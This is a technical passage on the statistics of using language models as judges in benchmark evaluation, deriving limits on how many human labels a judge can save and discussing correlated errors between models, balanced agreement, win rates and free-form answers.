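- If AG is below 2/3, the best gap is 1 − 1.5 × AG. The squared correlation is then AG²/(2 − AG)², which stays below 1/4.
- If AG is above 2/3, the smallest possible gap is best. As the gap shrinks to zero, ρ² approaches (2AG − 1)/(2AG), which rises towards 1/2 as AG approaches 1.

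The largest of these values is 1/2, which proves the theorem. No real case reaches 1/2, because AG and b would both have to equal 1.

At AG = b, the last formula is (2b − 1)/(2b), which equals the 1 − 1/(2b) from the counting proof, so the two proofs agree on the boundary. Counting gives a limit for an evaluator who knows roughly how accurate the model is. The calculation by Dorner and colleagues also gives a limit for an evaluator who knows only the agreement rate. If AG is at least 2/3 and the model's accuracy is at least AG, then τ ≤ 2AG. For any such model, a judge with an agreement rate of 85% could not exceed τ = 1.7.

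An evaluator who knows both numbers can stop after the first step of their calculation. The end q = 1 always gives at least as high a squared correlation as q = 0 when AG is at least 0.5. Putting q = 1 into the formula for τ and simplifying gives

highest possible τ = b × [1 + (1 − b)/(1 − AG)]

For the running example, this bound is 0.9 × (1 + 0.10/0.12) = 1.65, tighter than both 2b = 1.8 and 2AG = 1.76. The actual value, 1.32, is lower still because of how the judge's errors divide between false passes and false fails.

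The counting proof is easier to extend because it doesn't require exactly two groups. It also works for a judge whose verdicts sort answers into many groups, such as one that gives probabilities, provided that at least half of the answers in each group are right.

### When the judge is better than the model

A judge that beats the model can save more than half the labels, but how much more depends on how many errors it makes. The error ratio, ε, compares the judge's disagreement rate with the model's error rate:

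ε = (1 − AG)/(1 − b)

The theorem covers ε ≥ 1. A judge with ε = 0.5 disagrees with the truth half as often as the model does, which is 5% of the time if the model is 90% accurate.

Counting also gives a bound for better judges. If AG is above b, and b is at least 0.5, fewer than half of the failed answers are right and at least half of the passed answers are. In both groups, then, the judge's errors are the minority. The variance of the true score in a group is the minority share times the majority share, and the majority share is at least 1/2. So the variance within each group is at least half the judge's error rate in that group. Averaging over both groups gives

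variance within the groups ≥ (1 − AG)/2 = ε(1 − b)/2

and dividing b(1 − b) by this gives

τ ≤ 2b/ε

The judge in the earlier example, with 96% agreement, has ε = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, so its bound is 4.5, while its actual factor was 2.53.

Dorner and colleagues state the bound as 2/ε. They first derive ρ² ≤ 1 − ε/(2b), which is equivalent to τ ≤ 2b/ε, and then replace b with 1 to get a formula that holds for every model. This makes their bound 11% higher than 2b/ε at b = 0.9 and 67% higher at b = 0.6.

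The paper's proof for binary verdicts also has a gap when ε is below 1. Partway through, it sets ε to 1 and then uses AG ≤ b, which is false for a judge that is better than the model. The result is still correct, since the counting argument proves it without that step.

These bounds show how accurate a judge must be for a given saving. Suppose an evaluator wants to save 90% of the labels, a factor of τ = 10, for a model that is 90% accurate. Then 2b/ε must be at least 10, so ε can be at most 0.18. Since the model is wrong 10% of the time, the judge can disagree with the truth on at most 1.8% of answers. The published bound, 2/ε, would allow 2%.

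An error rate of 1.8% is necessary for a tenfold saving but not sufficient. The exact limit for binary verdicts is lower than 2b/ε when the judge is better than the model. To find it, fix b and AG and imagine changing the mix of false passes and false fails. A group with x right and y wrong answers contributes xy/(x + y) to the variance. This is a concave function, meaning that its graph never bends upwards along a straight line, and so the total variance is lowest when the mix is at one extreme. If all the errors are false fails, τ is b(1 + 1/ε). If they are all false passes, τ is 1 − b + b/ε, which is no higher when b is at least 0.5. Therefore

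highest possible τ = b(1 + 1/ε)

This is the formula from the published proof again, now extended to judges that are better than the model. At ε = 1 it equals 2b. For a model that is 90% accurate, the three limits compare as follows:

| Judge's disagreement rate | Error ratio (ε) | Published bound, 2/ε | Counting bound, 2b/ε | Exact limit, b(1 + 1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
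| 5% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 1.8% | 0.18 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 9.9 |

If the judge disagrees with the truth on 1.8% of answers, even the most favourable mix of errors gives only τ = 5.9. A tenfold saving requires a rate just below 1%, or about one judge error for every ten model errors. The requirement becomes stricter as models improve. For a model that is 99% accurate, the judge could disagree with the truth on only about 0.11% of answers.

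The exact limit also shows what happens when the judge stays the same while the models get better. On questions with two possible answers, where the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy, a judge that is 90% accurate has these limits:

| Model accuracy | Highest possible τ | Largest share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.80 | 64% |
| 80% | 2.40 | 58% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 95% | 1.43 | 30% |
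| 99% | 1.09 | 8% |

The judge makes the same number of errors in every row. But a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, so correct answers make up a larger share of those the judge fails. When the model is 99% accurate, the judge makes ten errors for every one the model makes, and the evaluator needs almost as many labels as without a judge.

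## When is the factor of two reached, and when is there no saving at all?

A judge reaches the bound τ = 2b if every wrong answer contributes exactly 1/2 to the variance, the smallest amount possible when AG ≤ b. For this to happen, the judge must fail every wrong answer, and exactly half of the answers it fails must be right.

### A judge that reaches the limit

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. The judge passes 800 of the right answers and fails the other 200, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. Its verdict is correct on 900 answers, so AG = b = 0.9. The passed answers contribute no variance because they are all right. Half of the 200 failed answers are right, so each contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, for a total of 50. Without the judge's verdicts, the total would be 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90, so τ = 90/50 = 1.8.

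The theorem by Dorner and colleagues requires a true negative rate below 1, but a judge can get arbitrarily close to 1.8 by missing few enough wrong answers. Failing more right answers also lowers the saving. If the judge fails 150 right answers instead of 100, 60% of the answers it fails are right, and τ drops to 1.5.

The same construction works for any model that is right more than half the time:

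| Model accuracy (b) | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Answers the judge fails | Variance without judge | Variance with judge | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 | 800 | 240 | 200 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 400 | 160 | 100 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 50 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 5 | 1.98 |

The judge lowers each wrong answer's contribution to the variance from b, the model's accuracy, to 1/2. For a model that is 60% accurate, wrong answers are already common, so the contribution falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. For a model that is 99% accurate, it falls by almost half, from 0.99 to 0.5. A factor of exactly 2 would require b = 1, but such a model gives no wrong answers, so there is no variance to reduce.

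Getting close to 2 also requires a very good judge. In the last row, the judge has to mark all 10 wrong answers as wrong, along with only 10 of the 990 right ones.

### Why the kind of error matters

If b and AG stay at 0.9 but the judge's 100 errors are split evenly into 50 false passes and 50 false fails, the judge passes 900 answers, of which 850 are right, and fails 100, of which 50 are right. The 50 wrong answers in the passed group contribute 0.944 each and the 50 in the failed group contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 72.2. So τ falls from 1.8 to about 1.25, and the share of labels saved falls from 44% to 20%.

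In every row of the next table, the judge makes 100 errors on the same 1,000 answers:

| False passes | False fails | True positive rate | True negative rate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 89% | 100% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 1.64 |
| 25 | 75 | 92% | 75% | 1.46 |
| 50 | 50 | 94% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 75 | 25 | 97% | 25% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

False passes reduce the saving more than false fails do because wrong answers are scarce. Fifty false passes mix half of all the wrong answers in with the right ones, where each wrong answer adds between 0.90 and 0.99 to the variance. Fifty false fails misclassify only 5.6% of the right answers. If the model is wrong more often than right, false fails reduce the saving more.

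On questions with two possible answers, a judge that marks by its own answers wrongly passes an answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the model. So the first column of the table shows how many mistakes a model and an equally accurate judge share. The judge reaches the factor-of-two limit if they never get the same question wrong. If their errors are independent, they share 10 mistakes and τ is 1.64. If they make all the same mistakes, the judge passes every answer.

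Real models share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, a larger share of the errors made by judges that mark by their own answers will be wrong answers marked as correct, which reduce label savings more than correct answers marked as wrong.

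Judges that assess open-ended work can have the same problem. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge model-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

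A judge that passed exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts on 91% of this material, slightly less often than a program that passes everything. Its τ would be only 1.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A judge with those rates would agree with the experts on about 82% of the material, but its τ would be 1.07, so the two judges would save almost the same number of labels.

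### An unbiased judge that saves nothing

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time, have no bias at all, and still save no labels. Suppose b = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is 82%. The 90 false passes cancel the 90 false fails, so the judge's pass rate is 90%, the same as the model's accuracy. But 90% of answers are right whether the judge passes or fails them. A verdict therefore gives no information about whether an answer is right, so the squared correlation is zero and τ = 1.

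The evaluator still needs labels here, even though the pass share equals the model's accuracy, because without them the evaluator can't know that the bias is zero. A program that passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would produce the same table. It would also pass 90% of the answers from a model that is right only half the time.

Measuring the bias is harder than measuring the accuracy directly. The difference between verdict and true score has variance 0.18, while the true score alone has variance 0.09. An evaluator would therefore need 2,000 labels to estimate the bias as precisely as 1,000 labels estimate the accuracy. The original PPI estimate would have twice the variance of an estimate from the labels alone, and the best weight on the judge's verdicts in tuned PPI is zero.

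Dorner and colleagues proved that for every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, there is a judge that has zero bias but saves no labels. Let b be the model's accuracy, and let p and q be the judge's accuracy on the model's right and wrong answers. The verdicts are useless whenever p + q = 1, because the judge then passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. If p = b as well, the bias is also zero. With b = 0.99, a judge that meets both conditions agrees with the truth on 98% of answers and still saves no labels.

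### When the model is strictly better than the judge

There is also almost no saving in the case that reversed the ranking of models, where questions have two possible answers and the model is strictly better than the judge. The judge then passes all the model's wrong answers, so q = 0.

Suppose the judge is 80% accurate and the model 90%. Suppose also that, of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 900, of which 800 are right, and fails 100, all of which are right. The correlation between verdict and true score is negative, because the failed answers are all right while only 89% of the passed ones are.

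Tuned PPI can still save labels when the correlation is negative, because it can use a negative weight. The weight here is −0.11, so a higher pass share lowers the estimate.

The saving is small because the correlation is only −0.11. All 100 wrong answers are in the passed group, where each contributes 0.889, compared with 0.9 before. τ is therefore 1.0125, a saving of 1.2%. At this correlation, the rule of thumb from Mani and colleagues implies that tuned PPI with split labels would need more than 166 labels to gain anything.

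The same calculation gives the limit for any judge accuracy, x. The passed group consists of a share x of all answers that are right and a share 1 − b that are wrong. Dividing b by the share of right answers in that group gives

τ = b(x + 1 − b)/x

The two factors b and x + 1 − b always add up to 1 + x, so their product is largest when they are equal. Therefore

τ ≤ (1 + x)²/(4x)

This bound is 1.003 for a judge that is 90% accurate and 1.0125 for one that is 80% accurate. It rises to 1.125 as the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, with a model that is 75% accurate. Dorner and colleagues therefore give 1.125 as the bound for every judge that does better than guessing, which means the verdicts save at most a ninth of the labels.

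The bound applies only to perfectly nested errors. Real judges sometimes catch mistakes made by a better model, which makes larger savings possible.

### Balanced agreement

Raw agreement predicts savings poorly because it weights the judge's true positive and true negative rates by how common each kind of answer is. When b = 0.9, the true negative rate gets only 10% of the weight.

Dorner and colleagues propose balanced agreement instead, the plain average of the two rates:

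BA = (p + q)/2

It is 1/2 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, including one that passes everything. They proved that it bounds the squared correlation from both sides:

4b(1 − b)(2BA − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2BA − 1|

Both bounds follow from writing the squared correlation as a product:

ρ² = (p + q − 1)(R₁ − R₀)

The factor p + q − 1, which equals 2BA − 1, is the judge's pass rate on right answers minus its pass rate on wrong answers. R₁ − R₀ is the share of right answers in the passed group minus the share in the failed group. Its absolute value cannot exceed 1, which gives the upper bound. It also equals b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)/[v(1 − v)], where v is the pass share. The lower bound follows because v(1 − v) is at most 1/4.

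The table compares five judges of a model that is 90% accurate. With unlimited verdicts, ρ² is the share of labels saved.

| Judge | Agreement | Balanced agreement | Lower bound on ρ² | ρ² | Upper bound on ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false passes, 100 false fails | 90% | 94% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Running example (p = 0.9, q = 0.7) | 88% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50 false passes, 50 false fails | 90% | 72% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
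| Zero bias, no information | 82% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% accurate, model strictly better | 80% | 44% | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The judge in the running example saves more labels than the one with evenly split errors, although its agreement rate is lower. Balanced agreement ranks these two judges correctly. When balanced agreement is below 50%, as in the last row, the saving depends on how far below 50% it is.

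The upper bound also implies that if balanced agreement is at least 50%, the share of labels saved cannot exceed the lower of p and q. A judge that catches 25% of the wrong answers therefore cannot save more than 25% of the labels. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

The lower bound is nearly exact when the pass share is close to one half, as it often is when the benchmark measures a win rate between similar models. Chen and colleagues estimated p and q for two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, using human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Balanced agreement ranged from 57% to 73%, which corresponds to saving about 2% to 21% of the labels. These figures are rough because each estimate rests on fewer than 50 votes.

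Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the same measure in *Balanced Accuracy*, but for choosing a judge whose raw verdicts will rank models correctly. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. The simulation assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model.

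An example from Collot and colleagues shows that choosing a judge by balanced agreement can still save fewer labels. Among 1,000 responses, 200 showed the behaviour the judges were meant to detect. Judge A detected 50 of these and raised 20 false alarms. Judge B detected 40 and raised none. Balanced agreement is slightly higher for A, at 61% against 60%, but the squared correlation is 0.12 for A and 0.17 for B. Judge B would save more labels because its detections are always correct, which makes R₁ − R₀ larger. Collot and colleagues also note that methods for correcting bias need a high correlation.

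An evaluator with rough values for b, p and q can avoid this problem by calculating the squared correlation itself, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests for planning a study:

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)²/[v(1 − v)]

This also accounts for the model's accuracy, which balanced agreement leaves out. A judge with p = q = 0.9 always has a balanced agreement of 90%. With unlimited verdicts, it could save 64% of the labels if the model is right half the time, 39% if the model is 90% accurate, and only 7% if the model is 99% accurate.

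## What does “no more accurate” mean beyond two-answer questions?

The theorem compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's accuracy. This compares their accuracy on the same task only if the judge's agreement rate equals its own accuracy, which is usually not the case when there are more than two possible answers.

### Agreement and the judge's own accuracy

Suppose the judge marks by answering each question itself and passing the model's answer if the two match, as the judges did when Dorner and colleagues used them on MMLU. Five things can happen:

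| Judge's own answer | Model's answer | Verdict | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Fail | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Fail | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Pass | No |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Fail | Yes |

The verdict is correct whenever the judge is right. It is also correct in the last row, where the judge doesn't know the answer but still fails a wrong one. Adding up the rows gives

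AG = judge accuracy + share of questions that both get wrong with different answers

With two possible answers, only one is wrong, so the case in the last row never occurs and AG equals the judge's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues point out that with more options, the judge's accuracy is only a lower limit on AG, which then depends on the evaluated model as well as the judge.

The condition AG ≤ b is therefore stricter than requiring that the judge be no more accurate than the model. The model's accuracy must exceed the judge's by at least the share of questions in the last row. If the two are equally accurate, a single question on which they give different wrong answers violates the condition.

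Breaking the theorem's condition slightly doesn't matter much. Suppose the model is 90% accurate, the judge is 85% accurate, and both are wrong on 8% of questions, giving different answers on three quarters of those. Then AG is 85% + 6% = 91%, just above b (90%). The theorem no longer applies, but the highest possible τ is still only 1.9, by the formula derived earlier, b × [1 + (1 − b)/(1 − AG)].

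### An equally accurate judge that saves two thirds of the labels

Larger violations are possible. In an invented example, a judge and a model each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and get 600 right. Both are right on 500 questions and both are wrong on 300. Only the model is right on another 100, and only the judge is right on the remaining 100.

Suppose first that the judge and the model never give the same wrong answer. The judge passes only the 500 answers on which both are right. It fails the other 500, of which 100 are right and 400 are wrong. A group with x right and y wrong answers contributes xy/(x + y) to the variance, so the failed group contributes 100 × 400/500 = 80 and the passed group contributes nothing. Without the judge, the total is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 240. So τ = 240/80 = 3, even though the judge is exactly as accurate as the model.

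Now suppose the judge and the model give the same wrong answer on 100 of the 300 questions. The judge passes those 100 answers, so the passed group contributes 500 × 100/600 = 83.3. The failed group contributes 100 × 300/400 = 75, and τ drops to 240/158.3, or about 1.5.

The coincidence rate is the share of jointly missed questions on which the judge and the model give the same wrong answer. The next table gives τ for several coincidence rates. It also includes a stronger pair, each 90% accurate, with both right on 875 questions and both wrong on 75. In each pair, the judge misses three quarters of the questions the model misses.

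| Coincidence rate | AG, both 60% accurate | τ | AG, both 90% accurate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3.00 | 97.5% | 4.50 |
| 33% | 80% | 1.52 | 95% | 2.09 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.19 | 93% | 1.50 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.01 | 90% | 1.10 |

Every row except the last violates the condition AG ≤ b. But τ exceeds 2 only if the coincidence rate is below about 15% for the weaker pair, or about 36% for the stronger one. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would have a coincidence rate of 33%. So whether an equally accurate judge can beat the factor of two on multiple-choice questions depends largely on how often models make the same mistake, which has to be measured.

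### How often models give the same wrong answer

On the four-option questions of the HELM leaderboard, the average coincidence rate was 60%. At that rate, τ stays well below 2 for both pairs in the table. Kim and colleagues also measured 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace. More than 80% of those questions had ten options, so choosing wrong answers at random would have produced a coincidence rate of 13%. The actual average was 42%, and every pair of models exceeded the random rate. A rate of 42% would give τ of about 1.4 for the weaker pair in the example and 1.8 for the stronger one. More options help the evaluator, but much less than they would if models chose their wrong answers at random.

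Individual pairs varied widely around these averages. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture tended to agree more often when both were wrong. Some apparently unrelated models did too. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Using one to judge the other would produce a false pass for almost every shared error, as if the questions had only two options.

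More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At a coincidence rate of 87%, τ would be 1.05 for the weaker pair in the example and 1.20 for the stronger one. But the 87% may not be comparable with the figures from Kim and colleagues. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the rate for pairs of models would be lower.

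Some of the coincidences came from the questions themselves. Among the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, while the models preferred a specific, plausible one. An older paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), reports similar coincidences among the 160 questions in the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

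Otherwise dissimilar models can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, so researchers correct for this when measuring how alike models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Shared wrong answers were still more common than this baseline predicted. When they grouped the pairs by how differently the two models write, the groups' average excess ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found an excess between GPT-4.1 and two smaller Claude models in a small exploratory comparison, after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain answers. *The Subjectivity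 of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on the chance baseline and on which models and questions the researchers choose.

An evaluator who wants to save labels needs the uncorrected rate, because a false pass adds the same variance whether the two models are alike or the question has one tempting wrong option. The saving therefore depends on the models and questions, not on the choice of baseline, and none of these averages can replace a measurement for the specific judge and model being used.

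On two-answer questions the coincidence rate is always 100%, but the number of questions both models get wrong varies. The usual measure of this is the error correlation φ, which is the correlation, across questions, between one model being wrong and the other being wrong. If both models have accuracy b, the share of questions they both get wrong is (1 − b)² + φb(1 − b).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on AlphaNLI, a reasoning task with two possible answers, and found an average error correlation of 0.33. On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two replies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 0.42 for frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. For a judge and a model that are each 90% accurate, these correlations imply the following savings, if the two-answer task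 is the exam that the evaluator is marking:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.64 |
| 0.33 | 4.0% | 1.32 |
| 0.42 | 4.8% | 1.26 |

Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) reduced the shared errors here, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Changing providers would not have reduced them. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on RewardBench, which offsets some of the gain for the evaluator.

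### Models that are wrong more often than right

When b is below one half, swapping right and wrong in the counting proof gives τ ≤ 2(1 − b), provided that 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ 1 − b. This limit can easily apply to an equally accurate judge on hard multiple-choice questions. Suppose a judge and a model each get 200 of 1,000 hard four-option questions right, including 120 that both get right, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of the 720 questions that both miss. The judge passes 360 of the model's answers, of which 120 are right, and fails 640, of which 560 are wrong. AG is 68%, which is more than three times the model's accuracy but below the 80% that a program would reach by failing every answer. τ is only 160/150, or 1.07.

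The formula for the highest possible τ extends in the same way. Write B for the larger of b and 1 − b. Then for any agreement rate of at least one half,

highest possible τ = B + b(1 − b)/(1 − AG)

When b is above one half, this is the earlier formula multiplied out, and it is reached only if all the judge's errors are false fails. When b is below one half, the errors must all be false passes.

### Win rates near one half

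In an arena benchmark, the model's "accuracy" is its win rate, which is close to 50% against opponents of similar strength. The theorem then applies to almost no cases. At b = 0.5, its condition holds only if the agreement rate AG is exactly 50%. Since AG is then (p + q)/2, this means p + q = 1 and the verdicts carry no information, so any useful judge violates the condition.

That doesn't make large savings easy. Putting b = 0.5 into the formula gives

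highest possible τ = 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − AG)

This exceeds 2 only when 0.25/(1 − AG) exceeds 1.5, which means 1 − AG is below 1/6. The judge must agree with the human raters on more than five in six comparisons (83.3%).

Even that is enough only if all the judge's errors are of one kind. If it makes false passes and false fails equally often, p and q both equal AG and the squared correlation is (2AG − 1)², which exceeds one half only when AG is above 85.4%. An even split is the worst mix of errors at b = 0.5, by the concavity argument used for the exact limit. Every judge therefore lies between the two columns below.

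| Agreement rate at a 50% win rate | τ, errors split evenly | τ, errors all of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 83.3% | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 3.00 |

The agreement of about 85% between AI judges and experts on MT-Bench sits almost exactly at the threshold.

The same formula gives the agreement needed for τ > 2 at other accuracies or win rates. Setting it equal to 2 and solving for AG when b is at least one half gives AG = 1 − b(1 − b)/(2 − b):

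| Accuracy or win rate (b) | Agreement needed for τ > 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 83.3% |
| 60% | above 82.9% |
| 70% | above 83.8% |
| 80% | above 86.7% |
| 90% | above 91.8% |

The requirement is lowest, at 82.8%, when b is about 59%. By symmetry, the same minimum applies when b is below one half. So no judge with an agreement rate between 50% and 82.8% can save more than half the labels, whatever the model's accuracy. This rule is useful for win rates because it doesn't require a definition of "no more accurate than the model" for them.

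A win rate also depends on the opponents. Suppose a judge agrees with the raters on 85% of comparisons. Against equally strong opponents, the model wins half the time, AG is far above b, and τ could reach 2.17. Against weak opponents, the same model might win 90% of the time. If the judge's agreement stayed at 85%, AG would be below b and τ could be at most 1.5. In practice, agreement would probably change too, since lopsided comparisons are easier to judge. Still, changing the opponents can move a benchmark in or out of the theorem's range without any change in the model's or the judge's ability.

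### Judges that are nearly always wrong

The requirement that AG be at least one half excludes judges whose verdicts an evaluator could usefully reverse. Without a lower limit on AG, the theorem would be false. A judge that fails nearly every right answer and passes nearly every wrong one has an agreement rate close to zero, and therefore below b, but a squared correlation close to 1.

A mistake in the evaluation software could produce such a judge. If a script swaps the labels of the two replies before recording which one the judge preferred, a judge with 85% agreement appears to have 15%. Tuned PPI still works, because it gives these verdicts a negative weight.

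### Free-form answers

When a model has to write its own answer, its accuracy b and the judge's agreement rate AG are not on the same scale. A random guess at an open question is almost never right because there are countless possible answers, so b starts near zero. A judge choosing at random between two verdicts is right half the time. Dorner and colleagues therefore restrict their reading of the theorem to tasks where answering and judging are about equally difficult. The theorem itself doesn't require this restriction, and the limit holds for open-ended tasks too if AG lies between one half and b. But knowing that the judge would write worse answers than the model doesn't establish that AG ≤ b.

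How much judging differs from answering depends on what information the judge is given. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a judge with no reference answer or marking scheme as solving the question privately and passing answers that match its own solution. In this model, the judge recognises a right answer only if it can find that answer itself, so passing right answers is as hard as answering. Failing a wrong answer is easier, because the judge can do so with almost any other solution, even a wrong one.

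In their model, the judge's solution is independent of the model's answer, and its wrong solutions are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. A judge with accuracy x then passes right answers at rate x and wrong answers at rate (1 − x)/(k − 1). Chen, Wei and colleagues use these rates to predict how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and they show that it needs x > 1/k to do so at all. The same rates also determine τ. For a judge exactly as accurate as the model, they give:

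| Possible answers | AG, both 60% accurate | τ | AG, both 90% accurate | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.04 | 90% | 1.64 |
| 4 | 70.7% | 1.27 | 90.7% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 74.2% | 1.46 | 90.9% | 1.87 |
| Free text | 76% | 1.60 | 91% | 1.90 |

In the free-text row, wrong answers never coincide, and τ has a simple form. The judge passes only right answers. The failed group contains a share b(1 − b) of all answers that are right and a share 1 − b that are wrong, so its variance is b(1 − b)/(1 + b). Dividing b(1 − b) by this gives

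τ = 1 + b

So an equally accurate judge of free-form answers always violates the condition AG ≤ b, but if its errors are independent of the model's, it still saves less than half the labels.

The earlier example reached τ = 3 with the same accuracies of 60% because the judge and the model tended to miss the same questions. This helps the evaluator when their wrong answers never coincide, because on a question both miss, their answers differ and the judge correctly marks the model wrong. The judge becomes less useful if it gives the same wrong answers as the model. Real models tend to find the same questions difficult, but they also share some wrong answers. Even in free text, a common misconception can lead two models to the same wrong number.

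In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, judges without a reference answer did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers in research mathematics, but gave a usable signal on factual questions and graduate-level science. The researchers limit the model to single-answer questions without a marking scheme or outside evidence. They note that checking can be easier than solving, for example when an answer's units are enough to expose an error.

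An answer key changes the task more thoroughly, because the judge then only has to decide whether two texts say the same thing. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which six model configurations both wrote and marked answers to 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations. More reasoning effort raised a writer's marks by up to 14% of the maximum, but it made little difference to marking as long as the markers had the official answer. When the researchers removed that answer, the marks became inflated and unreliable, and the markers' effort began to matter.

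The Colombian law benchmark also contained 737 questions that called for written answers. Manrique and colleagues had GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1 score these against answers written by experts. GLM 5.2's own answers scored only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model scored above 0.45. Yet the two judges' ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.88 with the ranking from human experts, who scored a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. This shows that a model's score on its own answers is a poor guide to how well it judges others against expert answers. We can't infer the squared correlation on single answers from this result, because a ranking of 15 models can be right even when many individual scores are wrong.

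## Does the limit hold for probabilities, graded scores and several judges?

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how sure the judge is, so Dorner and colleagues also considered verdicts that can be any number from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice question, the verdict can be the probability the judge gives to the model's answer, as in their test with Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU. The true score is still 1 or 0. They proved a limit of two for these verdicts as well, but under a different condition that doesn't compare accuracies, so the limit doesn't always apply to a judge that is less accurate than the model.

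### How confidence can raise the saving

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the judge uses only three probabilities:

| Judge's probability that the answer is right | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right (R) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 716 | 4 | 99.4% | 4.0 |
| 40% | 180 | 20 | 90% | 18.0 |
| 5% | 4 | 76 | 5% | 3.8 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | | 25.8 |

The recalibrated verdict, R, is the share of right answers among all answers that receive the same verdict. The judge's 40% rating is far too low, since 90% of the answers that receive it are right.

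If the evaluator rounds these probabilities at 50%, the judge passes 720 answers and fails 280. Its agreement rate is 81%, well below the model's accuracy of 90%, so the original theorem applies to the rounded verdicts. It does not apply to the probabilities. With unlimited verdicts, the saving depends on how the evaluator uses them:

| Use of the verdicts | τ |
|---|---|
| Rounded to pass or fail | 1.34 |
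| Unchanged, in tuned PPI | 1.82 |
| Replaced by the recalibrated verdicts | 3.49 |

Rounding puts the 200 doubtful answers, most of which are right, in the same group as the 80 answers that are nearly all wrong. Tuned PPI on the raw probabilities does better, but a single weight can only stretch or shrink the judge's scale, so it cannot move 40% up to 90% while leaving 5% and 95% roughly where they are.

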